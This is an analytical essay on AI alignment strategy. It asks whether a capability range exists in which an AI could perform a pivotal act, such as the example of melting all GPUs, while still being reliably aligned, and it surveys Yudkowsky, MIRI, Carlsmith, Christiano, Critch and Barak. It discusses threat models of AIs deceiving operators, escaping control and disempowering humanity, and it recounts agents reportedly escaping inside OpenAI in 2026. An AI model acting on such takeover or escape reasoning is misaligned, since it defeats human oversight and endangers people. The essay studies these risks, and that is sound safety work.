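# Is there a safe window between the capability a pivotal act needs and the capability that can be reliably aligned?

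## What is a pivotal act, and what would a safe window for one be?

A *pivotal act* is an action, usually one that depends on advanced AI, that decisively improves humanity's chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the catastrophe Yudkowsky and MIRI have in mind, an AI far more capable than people pursues goals nobody meant it to have, and humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out. Some plans to prevent this rely on one decisive use of AI to stop everyone else from building such a system.

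An AI strong enough for people to change the world's course with it may also be strong enough to ruin the world, so they have to be able to trust it. A *safe window* for a pivotal act is the range of capability, if one exists, in which AI is strong enough for the act and developers can still be confident of making it trustworthy.

Developers need the AI to be *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what they intend. Alignment is separate from competence, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tells them apart by what happens when a failing system is made more capable (CNAS, 2026). More capability helps if the system was failing because it was too weak, but may do harm if it has learned the wrong objective. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets only gets better at pursuing them. So developers can't assume that waiting for stronger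 AI will make it safer to use.

### A guarded term

Yudkowsky wrote up much of the field's vocabulary on Arbital, an online reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it, because they will be tempted to argue that their favourite research projects are somehow relevant to saving the world.

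A sealed AI that can only prove theorems people have picked in advance is one of Arbital's examples of something that would not be pivotal. It might advance mathematics in ways that help alignment research, but it would be one input among many, and the world would be in as much danger as before. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either. An AI that scanned fifty researchers' brains and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would be pivotal. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have decades or centuries to work on it without rushing.

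Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are catastrophic. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

The word "pivotal" originally covered world-destroying events as well as world-saving ones. By late 2021 researchers were using it only for the good kind, and Arbital changed its entry to match. Destroying the world is presumably a good deal easier than securing it, so an estimate of the AI capability needed for a pivotal act would be much lower under the old usage, and it would not measure the capability needed to save the world.

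Loose use of the term also changes how much capability a pivotal act seems to need. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can count if it comes with a second step. Six years is enough for someone with a plan that will succeed within six years. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the remaining work is done, which could require much more capability from the AI that enforces it.

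Some researchers would drop the concept. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions, and that the safety of a complex system such as a nuclear power plant comes mostly from layers of smaller measures. Raemon answered that many vaguely helpful plans, even stacked together, don't add up to getting out of danger. If Kulveit is right, asking what one AI needs for one act may overestimate the capability required, since many weaker systems might together achieve the same result.

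### The minimal aligned AGI

MIRI (2017) set out the best-known plan of this kind in the strategy section of a fundraising post. MIRI worked backwards from a good long-run future, which it thought would need a stable period in which people can work out what they want without haste. That period can't begin until someone ends the *acute risk period*, the time during which somebody could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. Ending it takes some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was to have an AGI do a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The plan was to build a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with just enough capability to end the acute risk period.

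MIRI called for the minimum capability because it expected alignment to be very hard, and expected each added capability to make it substantially harder. Some readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do the bare minimum of safety work and then launch. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected this reading in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, writing that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to the minimum, because each further capability has to be aligned and adds another place where something can go wrong. Limited capability was not meant to be the main safeguard, and a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than intended. Bensinger added that the chain of steps was a forecast of what success would probably look like, and that MIRI did not intend to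 build an AGI itself.

Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017) gives much the same advice. The first AGI should carry out whichever plan requires the least dangerous *thinking*, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky to an outsider. Searching for strategies across every domain at once is more dangerous than searching within a single field, so designers should make broad searches rare and visible.

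The 2017 plan required a project with trustworthy leadership, strong security, and a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. The project's developers also had to understand what problem each part of their system was solving. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of its organisational conditions.

### Five limits on one scale

Whether anyone could build a minimal aligned AGI safely depends on where a few points fall on a scale of AI capability.

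| Letter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R | Required capability | The least AI capability with which anyone could carry out any pivotal act |
| A | Alignable limit | The greatest capability that developers can align with a stated level of confidence, given the methods they have |
| D | Danger threshold | The capability at which a misaligned AI could disempower humanity, given the defences in place |
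| C | Ceiling | The greatest capability that anyone can build, or beyond which more intelligence adds little real-world power |
| F | Frontier | The capability of the strongest AI that exists at a given time |

The safe window runs from R up to A, and is empty if A is below R.

D is the point at which mistakes stop being survivable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for halting AI progress, places the more serious and less reversible risk there, because systems at that level could permanently disempower humanity. Misaligned AI below D has already done harm, but humanity survived to learn about it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies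 by July. In August the public learned that the episode had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

As for A, current methods probably stop working at some level of capability. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), researchers expect most current techniques to work only over a limited range of capability, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The ceiling C is more speculative, though MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues at length that it is not at the human level.

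Putting all of this on one line is a simplification, because AI systems are strong at some things and weak at others, and what they can do in the world depends on the access people give them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who drew up a similar one-line model in 2025, concedes that capability has many dimensions but argues that the idea still applies. Developers would have to stay out of the unsafe regions of a space rather than below a single threshold.

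The order of R, D and A determines whether a pivotal act can be safe. The six possible orders reduce to three cases.

Suppose first that R is below D. Then an AI can be strong enough for the act but too weak to disempower anyone. Yudkowsky calls such an AI *passively safe*, because its weakness makes it harmless whatever its aims. An act within its reach is a *pivotal weak act*. This case covers three of the six orders, because the position of A matters little. A misaligned AI might do shoddy work or sabotage the project, but the developers would survive to notice and could try again. So even when A is below R, and the window as defined is empty, developers could attempt the act without risking disempowerment. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, flatly denies that any pivotal weak act exists.

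If R lies between D and A, as it does for the minimal aligned AGI, the act is possible, but whoever runs the AI is relying on it not to do something terrible that it could do. *AGI Ruin* compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the design properties that keep it from melting down.

If R is above both D and A, there is no window, because every AI that could perform the act could also end the world, and nobody can align it to the required standard. Developers could still take the risk of using one.

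A safe route to a pivotal act exists when R ≤ max(A, D). On a made-up scale, D might be 50 and R 60. If A is 70, the window is ten points wide. If A is 55, developers can safely run AIs a little past the danger threshold, but none of those AIs can end the acute risk period. The width matters because nobody knows R or A exactly or can build an AI to an exact capability. A project aiming for a window one point wide would probably miss it.

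### How much confidence?

A depends on how sure the developers have to be that alignment will succeed. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that they succeed in aligning an AI of capability *c* with the methods they have, and assume that *p* falls as *c* rises. If they require a probability of at least *q*, then A is the greatest *c* for which *p*(*c*) ≥ *q*. A higher *q* gives a lower A, and the window is open exactly when *p*(R) ≥ *q*.

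*AGI Ruin* sets a surprisingly lenient standard, given Yudkowsky's pessimism. He would accept a powerful AGI that performs a pivotal task if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He asks for good reason to believe that the system will not kill literally everyone, but does not require proof or an AI that shares human values exactly.

The engineering standard in MIRI's 2017 plan requires developers to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their account of the system's alignment, much as security professionals can explain why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. They may change the system only in ways that keep such an account possible. Unlike the first standard, this one doesn't involve a probability. A team might sincerely put its chances at better than even without being able to list the assumptions behind that estimate. It would meet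 the first standard, at least in its own view, but fail the second.

The choice of standard can determine whether the window is open, even when the AI and the methods stay the same. On the earlier made-up scale, R is 60. If the chance of successful alignment falls from 95% at capability 55 to 50% at capability 70, then a 50% standard puts A at 70 and the window is open, while a 95% standard puts A at 55 and the window is closed.

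Yudkowsky would probably reject the gentle slope in that example. *AGI Ruin* says that practically all the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to anything less than certain. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who managed that could get the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. If so, *p* drops steeply, and the lenient and strict standards put A in nearly the same place. *AGI Ruin* states this as a judgement, without deriving it. If the risk instead grows gradually with capability, the choice of standard could by itself determine whether a window exists.

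The definition of A is also ambiguous. It could mean the most capable AI that an ideally careful project could align, or the most capable AI that a real company would align under competitive pressure. Carlsmith notes that a developer who can build something safely can still choose to build it unsafely.

### The limits move

Companies raise F by training stronger models, and alignment research raises A. D rises when societies strengthen their defences, for instance by securing the computers that a rogue AI would try to take over. R may also rise, since an act that has to stop every rival project gets harder as projects multiply and hardware spreads.

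A safe pivotal act above D therefore requires A to reach R before anyone runs a misaligned system beyond D. This is hard because the condition applies to every developer, not only the leader. *AGI Ruin* estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and that progress in hardware and algorithms will keep bringing that ability within reach of weaker and weaker actors. A cautious leader who stops short of D gains nothing if a competitor goes past it. A must also reach R early enough to leave the leader time to build the AI and carry out the act, which is one reason MIRI wanted the project to have a substantial lead.

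MIRI has more or less given up on raising A in time and is now trying to hold F down. Its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) quotes Nate Soares's verdict from 2020 that the research push of 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI now thinks alignment research is very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. Since 2023 it has prioritized seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

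### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith describes much the same situation in terms of a developer's *capability frontier* and *safety range*. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far, so F is the highest frontier any developer has reached. The safety range extends to the most powerful AI the developer could build or deploy safely, under a chosen standard of safety. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the safety range.

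Carlsmith says the safety range can be extended by shaping what an AI wants or by limiting what it can do, including by hardening the wider world against it. An AI that can't disempower anyone is within the range even if nobody has managed to align it, so the range ends at A or D, whichever is higher.

The next essay in Carlsmith's series describes a *sweet spot*, a zone in which AIs are capable enough to radically improve civilisation's handling of the alignment problem but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. The improvement could come from better safety research, better judgement of risks or a greater ability to hold back dangerous development. The sweet spot ends at D even if developers could align far stronger systems, because its safety depends on what the AIs cannot do. Past D is what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where people have to rely on AIs choosing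 not to take over. If R is above D, the whole safe window lies inside the spicy zone.

The lower edge of the sweet spot may also differ from R. Carlsmith distrusts talk of pivotal acts because large improvements can come from many actions by many agents, none of them decisive. Kulveit's reason is similar. AIs might be able to help on that scale before any of them could carry out a decisive act.

Carlsmith calls the most pessimistic position the "no sweet spot view". On this view, by the time AIs can help radically, they can also disempower humanity, whatever countermeasures we take. This goes further than Yudkowsky's denial of pivotal weak acts, because it also rules out being saved by many smaller contributions that add up. Someone could accept this view and still believe in a safe window, but only if they thought alignment research could raise A above R even though every AI worth using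 is dangerous.

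## How capable must an AI be to carry out a pivotal act?

The required capability, R, is the lowest capability that would suffice for any pivotal act, so one easy act is enough to make R low. Someone who thinks R is high must believe that every pivotal act is hard, including the ones nobody has thought of.

A pivotal act is hard partly because of the task itself. Yudkowsky's examples tend to involve technology that doesn't exist yet, and the AI would get little practice at it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he points out that nobody could let an AI train by failing a million times to build nanotechnology or a thousand times to destroy the world's AI chips.

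A pivotal act takes more capability when people resist it. Unlike a cure for cancer, an act that shuts down rival AI projects has opponents, whom Yudkowsky puts "on roughly the same level as you". They can hide, prepare and retaliate, so the AI must be able to beat them as well as carry out the act.

The effect also has to last. In an online debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky expected that at best there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few actors had AGI. Somebody has to carry out the act within that period, and it has to keep working as better hardware and algorithms let more people build dangerous AI. An act that must last thirty years therefore has to also stop much weaker actors than one that must last three. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* noted that people use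 "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier, and it is enough to end the acute risk period.

R also falls as the political position of whoever attempts the act improves. A commenter on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Every realistic plan lies between these extremes.

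### The candidates

Arbital lists four kinds of potential pivotal act: uploading people (scanning their brains and running them as software), enhancing human intelligence, preventing hostile superintelligences, and designing advanced nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the other three.

Uploading requires a great deal of engineering. The AI in Arbital's example can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail, so it has to work out how to scan and run a brain accurately without simulating whole brains as tests. At 10,000 times normal speed, the fifty uploaded researchers can do a century of thinking in less than four days, and a six-month lead over rival projects gives them 5,000 years. The act doesn't have to stop anybody, at least until the researchers have finished, so it provokes less resistance than an attack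 on rivals and needs to hold for a much shorter time. But Arbital's list of possible catastrophes includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the cortex's algorithms, which someone quickly uses to build a misaligned AI.

The AI might not need to do all of that engineering alone. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests using AI labour on parts of the research, such as mapping the brain's wiring, improving scanners and running animal experiments. That would require less capability than inventing the whole technology at once, but would take longer.

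Human enhancement may need the least from AI. Arbital doesn't list it among the things an AGI would have to do. To count as pivotal, enhancement must make the best enhanced people significantly and qualitatively smarter than the smartest people alive today. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart, would not count. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least 120 would be a borderline case. Enhancement would produce better researchers, who would then need time to work. Carlsmith expects that developing it would take a while and would probably need a sustained global pause in AI development. If so, its low demand on AI is a little misleading, because somebody would have to hold back every AI project in the meantime.

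Preventing hostile superintelligences is the most direct candidate. Arbital describes a hoped-for version that is temporary and causes only acceptable collateral damage. The capabilities required depend on the method. Critch's essay mentions hacking rivals, destroying their hardware, campaigning to have them shut down by law, and threatening them. These methods require quite different skills, but they all meet resistance and have to reach every project that matters.

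Nanotechnology is a means to the other ends, so its value depends on what its owners do next. Yudkowsky nevertheless told Ngo that he hoped to survive, if at all, by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He thought this was lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than having it solve alignment, which would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail. So the act that needs the least capability may not be the safest to ask for.

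### Why Yudkowsky talks about melting GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example is using self-replicating nanomachines to "melt all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI. He says he doesn't advocate it. He thinks every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without scandal, so he chose an example he can disown when someone is outraged.

Yudkowsky calls melting GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act needs. The nanomachines would have to find their targets all over the open world, and developers would have to align the AI's handling of a huge number of details. He told Ngo that he had a more alignable act in mind, also outside the Overton window, but did not say what it was. He adds in *AGI Ruin* that if melting GPUs were the easiest option, it would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny proposing it.

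If melting the GPUs would be pivotal, R is at most the capability needed to do it. Yudkowsky calls the example a "mild" overestimate, which implies that R is not much lower, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the act he prefers. His reason for calling it an overestimate is mainly about alignment. His preferred act might need an AI nearly as capable but far easier to make safe, which would help open the window by raising A for that act while hardly changing R.

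The example of melting GPUs could even underestimate the capability needed, depending on how long the effect has to last. Chip factories could make more GPUs, so the AI would have to deal with the factories too or keep destroying the new GPUs.

### The argument against pivotal weak acts

Yudkowsky holds that no passively safe AI could do anything on this scale. Points 5 to 9 of *AGI Ruin* give the reasons, which come to six premises:

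1. A weak, harmless AI leaves the world in danger, because other people will later be able to build a stronger one and somebody will.
2. So, while only a few actors have AGI, one of them must use it for an act that stops anyone else from destroying the world.
3. People can't perform such an act now, because the actors they would have to stop are about as strong as they are and would resist.
4. An AI that makes the act possible must therefore be able to do things that people can't do and are not close to working out.
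5. Nobody can confine that ability to good uses, because the methods that best solve the problems people want solved also work on problems they would rather the AI left alone.
6. So an AI that can perform the act can also kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and only its design prevents it.

If all six hold, R is at or above D, so nobody could use a safe window without trusting a dangerous AI.

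Premise 1 is hard to dispute if, as it assumes, the world is no better defended when the stronger AI arrives. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival lab from destroying the world six months later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputes much of *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but he agrees that getting everyone to refrain from building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed. However, a weak AI that strengthened the world's defences would raise D, and the next reckless project might then do much less damage.

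Premise 2 moves from the need for a safer world to the need for one act. Critch, Christiano and Carlsmith all reject that move.

Premise 3 describes the present accurately, but "can't" covers both inability and unwillingness. No one knows how to build the nanomachines. Governments do know how to close data centres, but so far they have chosen not to. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* disputes many of the reasons people give for not trying, and counts cutting AI's funding and moving researchers to less risky work as ways to slow dangerous AI. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), and MIRI now works for such an agreement. If one could hold, people could carry out the act without AI, and R would be zero. *AGI Ruin* answers that even if all the powerful actors refrained together,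 they would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

### From "we can't" to "it must be dangerous"

The argument depends most on premise 4 and the inference Yudkowsky draws from it. As he told Ngo, "if it didn't require superintelligence, we could go do that thing right now". This inference leaves out AI that can do more than people can today but falls well short of superintelligence.

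Let H be what people can do without AI. Premise 3 shows only that R is above H, but the conclusion requires R to be at or above D. It follows only if D is so close to H that no pivotal act requires a capability between them. Yudkowsky seems to believe this. In point 10 of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that anything substantially smarter than people poses a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that just producing outputs for humans to look at would probably give a much smarter AI a way out. A reader who thinks D is well above H, perhaps because defences are good or because an AI needs many different skills to take over, can accept premise 3 and reject the conclusion.

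Superhuman ability at one thing doesn't make a system dangerous. *AGI Ruin* mentions AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither could disempower anybody. Yudkowsky concedes the general point. He told Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could save the world, building one would immediately become the obvious line of research. His claim is that no pivotal act is narrow enough, and his evidence is that people have looked for such an act and haven't found one. That is some support for his claim, but R is the minimum over all pivotal acts, including any that nobody has thought of, and only a fairly small group of people has looked.

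AI could also help people do things they can't do now without being much cleverer than they are, for example by supplying labour. Programmers know how to prove that a piece of software has no flaws of a certain kind, but they don't have enough labour to do it for all the software that matters. Carlsmith suggests that AI labour might verify enough code to change computer security worldwide. No individual AI would have to be better than a good human engineer.

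One objection to this, from Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, is that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. So a workforce of a billion modestly capable AIs isn't passively safe just because each member is. The danger differs from that of a single superintelligence, though, because the AIs would have to conspire, which gives their managers more chances to notice.

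Christiano expects developers to use early AI for big technical projects by training systems on small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations, at first with many humans involved. He says Yudkowsky's point that an AI can't practise nanotechnology a million times doesn't address this kind of system. He also thinks people could check much of what AIs propose, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify an answer than to find it. If he is right about both, an AI could contribute to an act that it could not carry out alone. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that somebody or something has to make the parts of the plan work together, and that people can't verify a plan when a mind much smarter than theirs wants them to misread it. So they disagree partly about how much smarter the AI has to be, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

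An AI can also change what people are willing to do. Critch argues that before any company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. For this, the AI only has to alarm the people who see it. It needs no power over the rivals and doesn't have to be above D.

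The argument works much better for acts that overpower people. An AI that lets one company shut down all its rivals, against their will and the will of the governments that protect them, can defeat organised human resistance across the world. That is very nearly the definition of D, so for forcible acts R ≥ D is close to true by definition. Christiano makes the related point that the same hard power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence. Uploading, enhancement and better defences don't require defeating anyone in the same way. For them, whether R ≥ D holds depends on whether the necessary inventions take an AI that could also turn them against us.

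Premise 5 is meant to settle that question. Yudkowsky says that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because both take the same skill. He told Ngo that humans design cars without having evolved a special part of the brain for it, and that GPT-3, an early language model, generalised even more widely than he had argued such systems would. The analogy is persuasive for tasks as similar as driving red and blue cars, but it is weaker evidence that an AI skilled at designing a brain scanner would also be skilled at deceiving its operators, seizing computers and outmanoeuvring an army. Premise 6 has the same weakness, and it also requires the AI to have access to the world as well as ability. I think Yudkowsky gives good reason to doubt that a weak AI could force a pivotal act on the world, but rather less reason to doubt that people and weak AIs could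 carry one out together.

### Is one act needed at all?

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group should therefore attack the others. A team that plans to do so has to hire people who tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other institutions will refuse to work with such a team, that its members will come to distrust each other, and that once they have powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Rivals who hear about the plan will fear for their property and physical safety, and will race harder.

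If he is right, the intention also raises R, because rivals who expect an attack prepare for it, and the project then needs a more capable AI to succeed. Critch objects to AGI companies planning to build a means of shutting down hardware in an emergency, though he doesn't mind humanity having one.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes an alternative to pivotal acts called a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions together produce a decisive change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts, and takes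 it as a reason not to want any single actor to attempt a pivotal act.

A pivotal process could need much less capability than a pivotal act, because consent removes much of the resistance and dividing the work means that no single AI has to be capable of all of it. It is doubtful that Critch's immune system would need much less. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software, who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated and need frequent updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. In that case the defenders would need AI about as capable as the AI they feared. Critch had deliberately set aside whether his immune system would be adequate, so the case for processes still lacks a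 worked example.

Christiano rejects the idea of a capability threshold, writing that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for aligned AI to reduce the risk greatly. He argues that AI can demonstrate the danger convincingly, help with alignment research, and use up "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities for growth that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit. He also thinks that by the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed us by more ordinary means or have transformed human research. On this view R is the wrong thing to measure, because AI starts reducing the risk long before it can do anything on Arbital's list.

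Carlsmith calls the cumulative version a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Some of the measures he lists would hinder a rogue AI: better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue activity, tools that detect manipulation, and faster diagnosis of new diseases in case an AI uses a biological weapon. Others would improve human decisions. AIs could forecast risks, negotiate agreements, or help design mechanisms inside chips that let countries verify each other's promises. These measures need different levels of capability, and Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can help with alignment research. So R becomes many smaller requirements, some of which may be well below D. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that AIs able to help this much would also have "dangerous rogue options".

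### The last reckless developer

All these views face the objection that even many improvements are no use if one developer ignores them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a version of this objection in response to Carlsmith. He argued that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limits, and that a diagram of one developer can't show that.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world. The chance of surviving twenty years is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a thousand small measures each cut the remaining risk by half a per cent, together they reduce the annual risk to about 0.7% of its original level (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007), and the chance of surviving twenty years rises to almost 99%. But if half of the original risk comes from developers whom none of the measures affect, the annual risk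 stays above 5%, and the chance of surviving twenty years stays below 36% no matter how many measures there are. So small measures can add up to safety, provided that they affect the most reckless developer or protect everyone else from what that developer builds.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, because attack is easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough, and resources are limited. Cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society seem unlikely to solve this. He thinks the only feasible options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGIs, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction. If so, R rises back to roughly Yudkowsky's estimate.

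In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues instead that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has more than fifty nuclear bombs and a badly misaligned leader. Two hundred years ago a country with its weapons might have ruled the world, but today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak pictures the world's computing power as divided among attackers, defenders and people going about their business. Greater intelligence helps both attackers and defenders, so the present balance can continue as long as the defenders have a large enough advantage in intelligence. He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, and that killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same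 number in many small attacks.

Barak also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that civilisation will be devastated by default once technology reaches a certain level. He expects aligned superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first, giving people time to prepare. He doesn't say that safety is guaranteed, or that a misaligned superintelligence couldn't do massive harm.

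The North Korean example supports only part of his case. Poverty and isolation stop North Korea from conquering the world, but they don't stop it from firing its missiles. Fear of retaliation is presumably the main deterrent, and it would deter an AI only if the AI had something to lose. It also wouldn't deter an AI that could kill everyone in a single attack, because nobody would be left to retaliate.

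On Barak's view, nobody has to prevent every misaligned AI, so R no longer applies in its original sense. But alignment becomes more demanding. The defenders need aligned AIs that can match whatever the attackers have for as long as attackers exist, so A has to keep up with the frontier indefinitely. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reaches a similar requirement in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because it leaves open what form the defense takes, but the system still needs aligned AI capable enough to run it.

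Byrnes and Barak differ mainly over whether attack beats defence. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, attackers have often had the advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have many weak points to secure. Whether defensive AI can reverse this is an open question. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that there is no special reason for a pre-emptive pivotal act if building defences is at least as easy as attacking. Good defences against one technology wouldn't be enough, since a misaligned superintelligence would choose a form of attack for which no good defence existed. This favours Byrnes's position if the AI can choose any form of attack, but Barak's if aligned AIs have already searched the same possibilities.

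An act that stops particular developers could also miss the source of the danger. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch argues that some of the processes leading to catastrophe don't depend on who takes part in them. Shutting down or aligning one company's systems would then leave its role open to others, and changing how society as a whole is organised might be easier.

### Time pressure from inside

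Even an act that stops every competitor may not gain much time. Thomas Cederborg argues this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* with a scenario that favors the plan. A group of people with enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes all outside threats, and keeps everyone calm and sane. If a majority of the group votes for it, the limited AI will launch a *sovereign AI*, which acts on its own authority to reshape the world. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

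The group plans to study the sovereign's goals at length before voting. But the newest members, who received the latest version of the enhancement, discover that it has changed their values. They may lose their votes if the others find out, so they have a reason to push for an immediate launch, and they are probably the most persuasive people in the group. A faction could also rush the launch for a more ordinary reason, without hiding anything. If a launch requires two thirds of the votes in a referendum, a faction that has them but is slowly shrinking may decide to act while it still can.

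In both cases people may launch an AI whose goals nobody has examined properly. Cederborg gives the example of Parliamentarian CEV, a proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want after ideal reflection. It would have given extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed this for many years. He adds that people clever enough to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal won't necessarily be good at finding flaws in that goal.

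One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not a pivotal act. Another replied that Cederborg's scenario closely matches Arbital's own example of uploaded researchers. Cederborg admits that the details are unlikely and offers the scenario only to show that halting competitors doesn't guarantee time to think. But it does reveal a weakness in estimates of how much time uploading would buy, since the politics of a group running at 10,000 times normal speed would accelerate along with its research.

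A more capable AI wouldn't obviously fix this, because Cederborg already assumes that the AI works perfectly, and the pressure comes from the people it protects. He proposes analysing possible goals for a sovereign AI now, before anyone attempts the act.

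## Can an AI be strong enough to help without being strong enough to harm?

AI systems have many skills, and the ones that would help with a pivotal act might not be the ones that make an AI dangerous. The argument that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act assumes that capability is one quantity, so that an AI that gets better at designing brain scanners also gets better at deceiving its operators.

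Suppose an AI has two skills, each scored from 0 to 100. Research skill, *s*, covers technical invention. Takeover skill, *t*, covers deceiving people, seizing computers and outmanoeuvring opponents. Some pivotal act needs *s* ≥ 70. The AI could disempower humanity once *s* + *t* ≥ 110, since it can partly make up for weak takeover skill by inventing weapons. Suppose too that nobody can align an AI past that threshold.

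| AI | Research skill | Takeover skill | Able to do the act? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, weaker | 55 | 55 | No | Yes |
| Even, stronger | 70 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Lopsided, weaker | 70 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Lopsided, stronger | 90 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

An evenly skilled AI becomes dangerous at 55, before it becomes useful at 70, so it has no safe window. An AI whose takeover skill stays at 20 also becomes useful at 70 but doesn't become dangerous until 90, so it has a safe window of twenty points.

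Whether anyone can build the lopsided AI depends on how much training it in research also raises its takeover skill. If each point of research skill brings *k* points of takeover skill, then *t* = *ks*. At *s* = 70, the AI stays below the danger line only if 70 + 70*k* < 110, so *k* must be less than about 0.57. These numbers are made up, but much of the disagreement about safe windows is about how large *k* is.

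Wentworth called the single scale in Carlsmith's model an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. He had more doubts about the safety range. Safety depends on much besides capability, including how well a company's staff coordinate, and he thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. He would separate the capability frontier from the safety range only if the two were mostly independent, or if most safety measures moved just one of them, and he doubts that either is true. Carlsmith replied that he had listed most of these complications in a footnote. He had tried richer models but returned to the simple one because risk tends to rise with capability and safety has to keep up.

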